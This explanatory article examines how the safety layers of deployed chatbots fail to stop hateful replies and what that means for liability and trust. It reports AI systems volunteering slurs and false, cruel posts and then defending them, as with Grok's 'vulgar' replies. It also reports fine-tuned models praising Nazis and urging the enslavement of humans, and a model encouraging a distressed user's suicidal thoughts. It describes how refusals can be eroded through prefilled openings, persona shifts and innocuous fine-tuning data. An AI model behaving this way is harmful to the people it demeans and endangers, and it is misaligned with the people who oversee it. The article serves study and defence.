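# How the safety filters of deployed chatbots fail, and what follows for product liability and trust

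## What stands between a language model and a hateful reply?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, run on large language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. That procedure does not keep out slurs or propaganda. The companies add safeguards through further training, written instructions and separate filtering programs, but these safeguards sometimes fail in public. In the best documented case so far, Grok posted antisemitic replies on the social network X in July 2025.

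A hateful reply that reaches a reader has usually got past several safeguards, not all controlled by the same people. An engineer can rewrite some of them in minutes, while changing others requires more training. Anyone who wants to know what went wrong, or whether the company should be liable, must first ask which safeguard failed.

### One message on its way through

Much of what shapes a chatbot's reply happens in pretraining, when developers train the model on text. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists publicly available data, third-party data and data generated by xAI itself. Public text includes plenty of hate, which the model learns along with everything else. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) warns that conversational models replicate derogatory associations in their data and can even amplify them. Developers can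 clean the data first, but according to research the paper reviews, a model trained on cleaner data may produce less toxic text spontaneously and still produce it when a prompt leads that way.

Developers then train the model further to decline or redirect harmful requests, a step called safety fine-tuning. For Grok 4.20, xAI started with worked examples of reasoning about the company's refusal policy. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies and penalises bad ones, on both harmful and harmless requests. It included the harmless requests to prevent over-refusal, where a model declines an innocent question because it resembles a harmful one. OpenAI (2025) publishes the rules it trains its models to follow in its Model Spec, where it concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect them. Safety fine-tuning gives a model a strong tendency to decline harmful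 requests, but that tendency can fail even in ordinary conversation.

The operator of a chatbot places a system prompt before the user's question. It contains standing instructions on tone, topics and limits, and the user usually never sees it. Since these instructions can conflict with what the user wants, developers also train the model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI puts its own fixed rules first, then its system messages, then instructions from the business that built the app, then the user's. Web pages and other fetched material have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a similar order, with the safety policy above the rest of the system prompt and the system prompt above the user.

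The model also learned this ranking in training, so the ranking is only as reliable as that training. xAI tested Grok 4.20 with an automated audit that pressed the model to cooperate with misuse. When the system prompt encouraged the misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of scenarios, compared with 16% for the older Grok 4. xAI attributed the increase to better instruction-following. The audit covered misuse in general rather than hateful text, but the trade-off looks hard to avoid, because a model that follows its operator's prompt more closely will also do so when the prompt is careless or malicious.

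A model's context is everything it reads before it replies: the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any posts or pages that the software fetched. Fetched text can lead to an offensive reply even when the user asks a harmless question and nobody intends harm. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname to give when asked for one, so it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by changing the prompts.

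Content filters are separate from the model that writes the reply. An input filter scores the user's message and blocks it if the score is above a set threshold. Anthropic runs several filters at once, each built from its Claude models to detect one type of harm, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When a filter is triggered, the system can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether.

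xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes input and topical filters on "some deployment surfaces". It lists child sexual abuse material, self-harm, and biological and chemical weapons as the harms they cover, with separate safeguards for hacking, but does not mention hateful text. The list may be incomplete. If it is complete, these filters do not screen requests for hateful text, which leaves the model's training and system prompt to prevent a hateful reply.

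The model now drafts its answer, and an output filter can score the draft. Users expect to watch the text appear as the model produces it, so the filter must either delay the reply or score it unfinished and risk cutting it off midway. For its live voice models, OpenAI checks what the user and the model say as the conversation unfolds, and can steer or interrupt the response. Some older evidence suggests that checking both sides helps. Dinan and colleagues describe an experiment that compared several defences, including cleaner training data and a list of banned phrases. The most successful was a classifier that substituted a canned response whenever it flagged either the user's message or the model's draft. Filters still let some harmful text through (a miss) and block some harmless text (a false alarm).

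If the reply goes out on a public platform, the only remaining safeguard is removal by moderators or automated systems. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, defines content moderation as the review and filtering of *user-generated* content. That definition fits poorly when the platform's own chatbot wrote the post.

Control over all this is divided, and so is the speed of repair:

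| Layer | Who controls it | How quickly it can change | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model's developer | Very slowly; in practice, with a new model | Training data, nothing from the conversation |
| Safety fine-tuning | The model's developer | Slowly: more training, then new tests | Acts through the model, on the whole context |
| System prompt | The operator, under any rules the developer sets | Within minutes, by editing text | Nothing; someone wrote it before the conversation began |
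| Conversation and fetched text | The user, other people who wrote the posts or pages, and the operator who decides what to fetch | With every message | This is the material itself |
| Input filter | The developer or the operator | Quickly for the blocking score, more slowly for retraining | The user's message, sometimes earlier turns |
| Output filter | The developer or the operator | As for the input filter | The draft reply, sometimes with the conversation |
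| Moderation after publication | The platform | Quickly for a single post, but after people have read it | The published reply, its thread and users' complaints |

The developer and operator of a chatbot are often the same company, as with ChatGPT or Grok. When a business uses another company's model, it takes on part of the safety work. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises businesses that build on Claude to consider restricting customers to a limited set of prompts, adding safety filters and suspending repeat offenders.

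The system prompt is easy to change, which makes it the easiest layer to repair but also an easy one to break. In May 2025, an "unauthorized" change to Grok's prompt led it to post a series of unsolicited replies about "white genocide" on X, according to the news article *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. xAI then began publishing its prompts.

Published safety scores may cover only part of the stack. For the main safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran the model without the surrounding safeguards to check that the model's underlying behaviour was good enough. This is a sensible check, but it does not measure how often a bad reply gets through the finished product, which also uses classifiers.

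### Complying, volunteering, endorsing

A chatbot *complies* when a user asks for hateful or extremist text and gets it. OpenAI's example is a request for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join the Islamic State. A model that writes the pamphlet breaks the rules even if it opens by disowning the group's views. Every layer has a chance to prevent this because the request itself is evidence of the danger. Complying with a blunt request also counts as a failure in ordinary use, because the user has not tricked the system. Zhang and colleagues treat deliberate manipulation of a model separately from harm that it produces unintentionally.

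Companies test for compliance with harmful requests more readily than for anything else. xAI, for instance, gave Grok 4.6 harmful requests in six languages and found that it complied with 0.93% of them. Such a test contains only requests the model should refuse, so a chatbot could pass it perfectly and still answer a question about football with a slur.

In *volunteering*, the user asks something innocent and the chatbot produces hateful text anyway, as in the "white genocide" replies. An input filter is almost useless here because the user's message contains nothing to catch. Prevention depends on the training, the system prompt and any checks on the output. Dinan and colleagues group complying and volunteering together as the "instigator effect". That grouping makes sense for counting harmful sentences, but it hides the main clue to which safeguard failed.

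A chatbot can also *endorse* hateful material that comes from the user or from a page, by agreeing with it or letting it pass. Dinan and colleagues call this the "yea-sayer effect" and link it to ELIZA, an early chatbot that repeated users' phrases back to them. Their example involves Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot. When researchers told it that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied, "Heck women:(". Even "I agree with you!", which is harmless by itself, is hateful after the wrong sentence, and an output filter that scores the reply without the conversation will pass it. In its explanation of the July 2025 failure, which Willison also reproduced, the @grok account said one cause was an instruction to "follow the tone and context", which had led the bot to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

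How hard a chatbot should push back is less settled. Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that between 5% and 30% of the messages users sent to social chatbots in 2018 were abusive. In one study they review, avoiding the subject worked best at keeping users from repeating the abuse, but a bot that changes the subject after a racist remark may seem to condone it. OpenAI wants its models to discourage users who are drifting toward extremism, but without moralising or lecturing. Two careful people could disagree about whether the same mild reply failed.

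### Hateful, extremist and unlawful text

Hateful output demeans or threatens people for a protected trait such as religion, ethnicity or disability. Extremist output praises, justifies or promotes a violent or supremacist movement or its claims. The two often occur together, but a recruitment pamphlet can be polite throughout, and a joke that degrades disabled people may have no connection to a movement. OpenAI has a separate rule for each, neither of which operators or users can override, and it also scored extremism and threatening hate separately in at least one set of safety tests. Researchers often use broader terms. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, "toxic" text includes plain swearing, so a count of toxic replies can include replies that aren't hateful.

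OpenAI's rules let a model quote a line from a 1930s antisemitic leaflet if it marks the line as propaganda and explains the harm, but prohibit the same line without that framing. A filter that matches words cannot distinguish between the two uses.

Whether a hateful text is unlawful depends on the country. The First Amendment protects most hateful speech in the United States from punishment by the government, whereas German criminal law forbids incitement to hatred and denial of the Holocaust. A company therefore cannot prevent all hateful text by training its model to obey the law. xAI trained Grok 4.20 to refuse requests with "a clear intent to violate the law" while answering sensitive or controversial ones. That wording leaves unclear whether Grok should write a lawful but vicious paragraph about immigrants. OpenAI's rule against demeaning protected groups prohibits such a paragraph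 even where the law permits it.

### When the reply is public

In a private chat, usually only the person who asked reads the reply. On X, a user can ask Grok a question under someone else's post, and the answer appears in the thread. The people it insults may well read it there, though they never opened a chatbot or agreed to its terms. Strangers can copy and share it before a moderator sees it. The model's context may also include posts by several people, any of whom can influence the answer.

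Newer models can also find a chatbot's public replies on the web. When Grok 4 searched for its surname, it found the "MechaHitler" meme, which had begun with an earlier Grok model's own words. But publicity also helps outsiders notice the failure, since a hateful reply in a private chat may leave no trace beyond the user's screen and the company's logs.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard early example of a public failure. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and apologised for it within days. Microsoft wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. In the first 24 hours, a group of users exploited a weakness that these preparations had missed, and Tay tweeted what Microsoft called "wildly inappropriate and reprehensible words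 and images". Microsoft took Tay offline and accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing this.

That is Microsoft's own account, in which the company blames a coordinated attack without explaining what the weakness was. Tay is therefore an imperfect example of failure in ordinary use, and it predates safety fine-tuning as chatbot makers now practise it. Its predecessor, XiaoIce, may be more instructive. Microsoft already had that chatbot in China, with some 40 million users, and described the experience as a great one. It launched Tay partly to learn whether a similar bot would do as well in "a radically different cultural environment".

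## Why does safety training give way in ordinary use?

Unlike Tay, today's major chatbots have had safety fine-tuning, and they mostly refuse blunt requests, such as one for a racist pamphlet. In ordinary use, this training can fail when people who aren't trying to defeat it ask for a rude joke, talk to the chatbot for hours, or use a model that a business has retrained. Much of the research on why safety training fails is based on deliberate attacks on fairly small models, so applying it to ordinary users often requires inference.

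### Trained to help and trained to refuse

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to do what users ask and to refuse some requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the resulting conflict "competing objectives". The paper used the idea to explain why attacks worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, both since replaced, but the conflict also arises without bad intent. When a novelist asks for convincing dialogue for a bigot, the training to do what users ask favors writing it, while the training to refuse some requests favors declining. The model has no separate rule for settling such cases, so it produces whichever reply the combined training has made more likely.

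Developers can't solve this by training the model to refuse more often across the board, because it would then refuse too many harmless requests. Training on harmless requests corrects for that but also makes the model more likely to answer in general, and xAI's audit of Grok 4.20 suggested that too much obedience causes problems too.

Wei and colleagues named a further problem "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers a far larger and more varied range of text than safety training does. The model therefore learns to write in languages, genres and formats that the safety examples did not cover, where it may answer as if it had no safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the same idea, again using attacks, and describes safety training as prone to overfitting, meaning that the model learns the patterns in its examples instead of the general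 rule. For example, a model may have been trained on thousands of refusals of crude racism in English but almost none of regional insults or hateful football chants.

Wei and colleagues thought larger models would not outgrow these problems. The conflict comes from what developers train for, so making models larger does not remove it, and a more capable model has more abilities that safety training can miss. This prediction is hard to check. Newer models such as Grok 4.6 reliably refuse blunt requests, but the argument concerned requests unlike those in the safety examples, and a test built from familiar kinds of harm is weak evidence of how models handle those.

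### A refusal a few words deep

Safety training can also be uneven within a single reply. For *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small models with public weights, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT. Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

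Those stock openings can prevent most harmful answers even in models without safety training. The base versions of both models, which had been through pretraining but not safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions for Llama and 85.4% for Gemma. When their replies were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who begin by apologising and declining don't usually go on to help, and the base models had already learned that pattern. Safety training could therefore get most of its measured effect by making one kind of opening more likely.

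To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models token by token (a token is the fragment of text that a model produces at each step). At every step a model gives each possible next token a probability. Call the trained model's probabilities *p* and the base model's *q*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

D = Σ p(w) × log( p(w) / q(w) )

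The sum runs over every possible next token *w*. If the two models assign the same probabilities, D is zero. If there are only two possible tokens, and the trained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90% while the base model gives it 10%, D is about 1.76, using natural logarithms. Qi and colleagues computed D at each position along a set of harmful answers and found that it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

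Researchers have traced this weakness in safety training to how developers train models. When people write example replies for a model to imitate, they don't write any that give half a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap because it scores replies that the model itself produces. A model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

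An ordinary user can run into this by chance, because chatbots usually choose each token with some randomness and a reply will occasionally omit the usual refusal. This is more likely when the user asks for a rude joke, since the natural reply begins with the joke. Shallow training best explains why a chatbot complies with a harmful request. It is a weaker explanation when a chatbot produces a slur unprompted, because there was no harmful request to refuse. Shallowness matters there only in the looser sense that little of the training affects the middle of a reply.

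Later work has mostly confirmed the finding but revised the explanation for it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. Average suppression was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 when the safety examples were taught in stages, so the weak protection in the middle of a reply was avoidable. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness to models learning to keep a text consistent with how it began. The weakness also extends beyond the opening, so a reply that starts as a refusal can still end unsafely.

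*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that as a harmful reply gets longer, signals inside the model increasingly distinguish it from harmless text, even though the model goes on writing it. The information needed to stop is present, but training hasn't connected it to the output. Safe behaviour may also depend on only a small part of the network. Among the studies that *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews, one attributes safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, components that carry information between words. Another finds that 5% of neurons account for over 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour.

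In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described shallowness as a known property of current models, but it cited Qi and colleagues for this. Their measure requires the base model, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to the newest commercial chatbots. Prateek Mittal, who co-wrote the paper with Qi, said in Princeton University's article *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper training was necessary but not sufficient.

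### "Vulgar" Grok

In early March 2026, users of X began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments with nothing held back. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, a Sky News report (Harris, 2026), describes public replies that included profane and racist abuse of Islam and Hinduism. Grok also blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 of them. Police made the same accusation at the time, and the victims' families spent decades disproving it. In 2016, new inquests found that the victims had been unlawfully killed.

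The posts also targeted other clubs' dead. An account with Celtic branding asked Grok to be vulgar about Rangers, the rival Glasgow club, and added "don't hold back". Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox stadium disaster. Manchester United reported posts about the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed 23 people, including eight players.

When users objected in the threads, Grok generated replies defending its posts. One reply about Hillsborough read, "This doesn't qualify as hate speech under UK law," on the grounds that football fans aren't a protected group. The posts about Islam and Hinduism demeaned people for their religion, so they were hateful in the usual sense. The posts about Liverpool supporters were false and cruel but didn't attack a protected trait. Whatever their legal status, a safeguard based on protected traits could let them through.

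The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". It said the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share content and requires them to prevent illegal content, including hatred. Elliott reported the same reaction for the radio station LBC in *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*, and noted that Ofcom, the communications regulator, knew of the posts. Elon Musk, who owns X, had written "Only Grok speaks the truth. Only truthful AI is safe" the day before Harris's report.

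The following Monday, Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, appeared before Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee. Its chair, Emily Thornberry, spoke of "the most appalling and offensive messages to Hillsborough victims". According to Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026), Fernández conceded that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and said that X had acted on the posts under its policies and that its engineers were investigating. Harris had already noticed that some "vulgar" requests were going unanswered, possibly because someone had blocked the wording.

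Fernández gave the committee no technical cause, so any account of the mechanism has to rely on research into other models. A request for vulgarity is mostly a request for a style. Plenty of vulgar writing doesn't insult anyone's religion, and a model that refused to produce any of it would be too strict. To answer well, the model must use swearing without expressing contempt, although the two often occur together in the text it learned from.

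*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) offers a clue to why safety training gives way. The researchers had three models with public weights play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the activity inside each network. They then subtracted the average activity across the roles from the activity when the model behaved normally. This gave them a direction, the "Assistant Axis", for measuring how far a model had moved from its default character. In Llama 3.3 70B, the traits least like that default included edginess, irreverence, sarcasm and flippancy. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to take on other characters. Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers models towards the helpful character but "only loosely tethers them to it".

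A user who asks for an edgy, irreverent reply may therefore be moving the model away from the character its developers trained it to have. That fits the Grok posts, though nobody has shown that it caused them. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) assigned seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the homicidal computer HAL 9000. At the start of a conversation, models with a persona answered harmful requests more often than the same models without one, and also refused more harmless requests. Discrimination was the only type of harmful request that personas did not make the models answer more often. Playing a character is different from being vulgar on request, and Grok wasn't among the models tested, but the result is a reason not to blame every hateful reply on a persona.

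### Do long conversations wear safety down?

A model's context includes the conversation, so a long exchange can change how the model behaves even if the system prompt stays the same. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a gradual move away from the model's intended character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews an older experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

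The topic of a conversation seems to matter more than its length. Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to questions kept models close to their default character. Models drifted from it when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Limiting the model's movement along the Assistant Axis reduced such replies, which suggests that the drift contributed to them.

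Studies disagree about whether chatbots become less safe when a user keeps pressing for something harmful. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that models from several developers gave safe replies less often as users persisted. A model that refused the first message might not refuse later. The experiments couldn't isolate the cause, so they don't show that conversation length alone explains the decline. *ADVERSA* (2026) also put leading models under sustained pressure but found no gradual decline in safety. In conversations where the pressure failed, replies varied at first and then settled towards refusal.

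The measurements are more reassuring for most people, who aren't pressing for anything harmful. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), as simulated users explained their innocent purpose during a conversation, the models became much more helpful and their replies only slightly more harmful. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned characters to models and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. The characters faded, and the models refused more and more harmful requests until they behaved much like models with no assigned character.

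These results are more compatible than they first appear. A model with an odd persona tends to slide back to its default, while certain kinds of intimate or introspective talk can pull a model away from that default. Very long conversations are also rare. Those used by Luz de Araujo and colleagues were longer than 99.99% of the exchanges in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. Length by itself looks like a minor cause of hateful replies in everyday use. The style a user asks for, or the posts already in a thread, can affect even the first reply.

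### Harmless lessons that weaken refusals

A model's safety also depends on any training it receives after its safety training. A business may fine-tune a chatbot on its customer-service records or on a public set of worked examples. This can weaken the model's safeguards even if nothing in the data is offensive. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers weakened models' safeguards using Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

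The damage seems to come from a small part of the data. In a 2024 study that Reddy and colleagues describe, He, Xia and Henderson selected 100 harmless examples whose effect on the model resembled that of harmful ones. After fine-tuning on them, attacks on the model succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. A disproportionate number of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

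The shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues found may explain why training on maths questions can weaken a model's refusal to write propaganda. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples and tracked where in its replies the model changed. Six updates raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the changes were largest in the first few tokens. Safety that depends mainly on how a reply opens is easy to train away. Innocent data that teaches a model to start on the answer at once, with a sum or the first item of a list, might also shift those openings, though this is conjecture.

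A business can't protect itself just by checking its training data for slurs. Toxicity filters and AI judges also struggle to identify the examples that weaken safety, because the text itself is inoffensive. The original developer's published safety scores describe the model before fine-tuning, so a business that fine-tunes it has to test it again.

### Bad code and praise for Nazis

Fine-tuning can have stranger effects than weakened refusals. In February 2025, researchers reported that teaching a model to write insecure code had made it malicious on subjects unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The fullest account is Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*.

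Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the reply was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. The researchers then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate rose to about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

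The control experiments rule out some simple explanations:

| What the researchers trained the model on | Did broad misalignment follow? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no request for it and no warning | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| The same insecure code, where the user had asked for it, for example for teaching | No similar effect |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No similar effect; the model became compliant instead |

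The teaching example is the most informative because the code was identical and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned something about the intent behind the replies as well as their content.

The model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested it with a standard list of them might find little wrong. It volunteered its praise of Nazis in answer to harmless questions.

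This could happen by accident, since Betley and colleagues discovered the effect without looking for it and narrow fine-tuning is common in industry. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial tips and unpopular aesthetic tastes, and with reinforcement learning in which models cheated on tasks. But most of the training sets were at least partly synthetic, and in one follow-up study, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, a share few companies would fail to notice. Betley and colleagues also caution that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

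Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has this effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that it erodes the earlier safety training and exposes what was underneath. Erosion can't fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, which had no safety training to lose. They warn that the rates for base models are hard to interpret, but the difference between training on secure and insecure code was large.

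A more popular explanation is that the model learns malicious personas from the countless malicious characters in its pretraining data, and fine-tuning on bad examples makes those patterns more active everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides strong support. It identified a set of directions in the network's activity that represented personas before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. These results are much better evidence than a correlation because the interventions could both prevent misalignment and cause it.

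In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the villainous persona in training data. They matched persona features in four models against a million web documents and found recurring stories of villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did, so the form of the training data evidently matters as well.

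Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that talk of an evil persona obscures what is going on. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each of 822 test questions was to the fine-tuning data. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Models that the researchers simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same.

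Li and colleagues also tried removing a supposedly general "misalignment direction". They took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and blocked it in one trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment in the second model rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all misaligned models share a single villainous persona. The scores are somewhat noisy, because the AI judge agreed only moderately with a human reader (a correlation of about 0.6), but noise alone would not explain the increase.

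The persona experiments show that particular internal patterns can cause the behaviour, and Li and colleagues' compatible finding is that these patterns differ between kinds of data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how it would score on particular questions afterwards. If that holds up in commercial systems, a developer could know where to look for problems before retraining a model.

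### Following the gradients back to the data

In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues asked whether anyone could work out which training examples had turned a model harmful. They compared the examples' gradients rather than their text, since insecure code looks nothing like praise for Nazis.

During training, software calculates a number called the loss, which is high when the model predicts an example badly. The gradient lists how quickly the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each of the model's internal weights. In its simplest form, training then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

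new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

An example's gradient describes how training on that example would change the model. Two texts that look unrelated can have similar gradients, so training on either would change the model in much the same way.

Reddy and colleagues took the 6,000 insecure coding examples from the original experiment and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They collected harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming from two models, one Qwen and one Mistral, that other researchers had fine-tuned on the insecure code. They then scored each coding example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those replies.

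The scores were judged by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model used to compute the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After it | After it, using the other model's harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
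| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

The link is clear for Mistral. In about 87 of 100 random pairs, the insecure example would have the higher score, though neither text mentions anything hateful or violent. For Qwen, the score does only somewhat better than a coin toss. When the researchers used Qwen to trace Mistral's harmful replies, the score was wrong about three times in four.

Both figures were fairly close to chance before fine-tuning, so the connection between bad code and harmful replies became visible only once the training had changed the model. The method could therefore help an investigator explain a failure, but it would not have warned a developer who used the original model to check the coding data beforehand.

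Reddy and colleagues had more success with the broader damage that ordinary fine-tuning does. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular public training set, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe replies, and found that models trained without the top 20% resisted attacks better. In one set of maths problems, the removed examples contained error messages from failed programs 1.71 times as often as the examples that stayed. Simple requests for a short Python function were also over-represented among the removed examples. One possible reason is that direct answers reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but Reddy and colleagues call the patterns "suggestive rather than established". A direct test would be to remove only the failed programs, retrain the model and see whether it became safer.

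## Why do content filters miss hateful text and block harmless text?

A content filter can stop a hateful reply that safety fine-tuning failed to prevent. But filters make mistakes too, and a filter set to let less hate through will usually block more harmless text.

### From text to score to action

Most filters are language models, often much smaller than the chatbot, trained on texts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) describes how businesses use commercial filters. The business sends text to the filter and gets back a score for each type of harm, for example 0.83 for hate and 0.12 for violence. The business then decides how high a score must be to count as a violation and how to respond to violations.

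A social network might delete a flagged post, hold it for review, add a warning or stop recommending it. Some networks send only the posts near the filter's threshold to a human moderator. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind a widely used filter called Perspective, advises against leaving the decision entirely to software. A chatbot has fewer options because its user is waiting for an answer, so in practice it either sends the draft answer or replaces it.

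The usual measures of a filter's errors are:

miss rate = hateful texts let through ÷ all hateful texts

false-alarm rate = harmless texts blocked ÷ all harmless texts

precision = hateful texts blocked ÷ all texts blocked

Lowering the threshold score at which a filter flags text reduces misses but adds false alarms. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial filters, including Perspective. On a collection of subtly hateful and harmless sentences, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its scores separated the two groups much better than that miss rate suggests, since a random hateful sentence scored higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences while wrongly flagging some more harmless ones.

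A threshold that works for one filter may be useless for another. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) tested several filters at a range of thresholds. Some performed about equally well across much of the range. Perspective and OpenAI's current filter, omni-moderation, did very well at their best threshold and noticeably worse on either side, while two older research filters were reliable only within a narrow range.

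### Rare hate among millions of replies

Even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of what it blocks. Suppose a chatbot drafts 10 million replies, and 1 in 10,000 is hateful. The filter catches 95% of the hateful drafts and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 950 hateful drafts and about 50,000 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful drafts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
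| Harmless drafts | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |

The filter misses 50 hateful draft replies and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. Of the 50,945 drafts it blocks, 950 are hateful, a precision of just under 2%. Precision is this low despite a low false-alarm rate because there are almost 10 million harmless drafts and only 1,000 hateful ones.

Suppose the company raises the threshold so that the filter catches 90% of hateful replies and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless ones. It then blocks about 5,000 harmless replies instead of 50,000, but lets through 100 hateful replies instead of 50. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does. A user who loses a harmless answer in a private chat can ask again, while a hateful reply on a public platform may reach thousands of people. A filter that still caught 95% of hateful replies could wrongly block only about 1 harmless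 reply in 10,500 if half the replies it blocked were to be hateful.

Published test results can hide this problem because researchers usually test filters on collections in which hate is common. *HateBench* (2025) assembled 7,838 texts that six language models had written about 34 identity groups, and nearly half were hateful. When Becker and colleagues ran omni-moderation on this collection, it caught 85% of the hateful texts with a precision of 82%. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless texts. At that rate, the filter in the invented example would block 1.6 million harmless replies, and only about 1 in 1,900 blocked replies would be hateful.

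A real chatbot's filter should do far better than that, because most ordinary replies are about things like recipes or spreadsheets and are unlikely to trigger it, whereas all the harmless texts in the collection concerned identity groups. But a company can infer almost nothing about precision in use from a precision of 82% in a test unless it also knows how common hateful drafts are.

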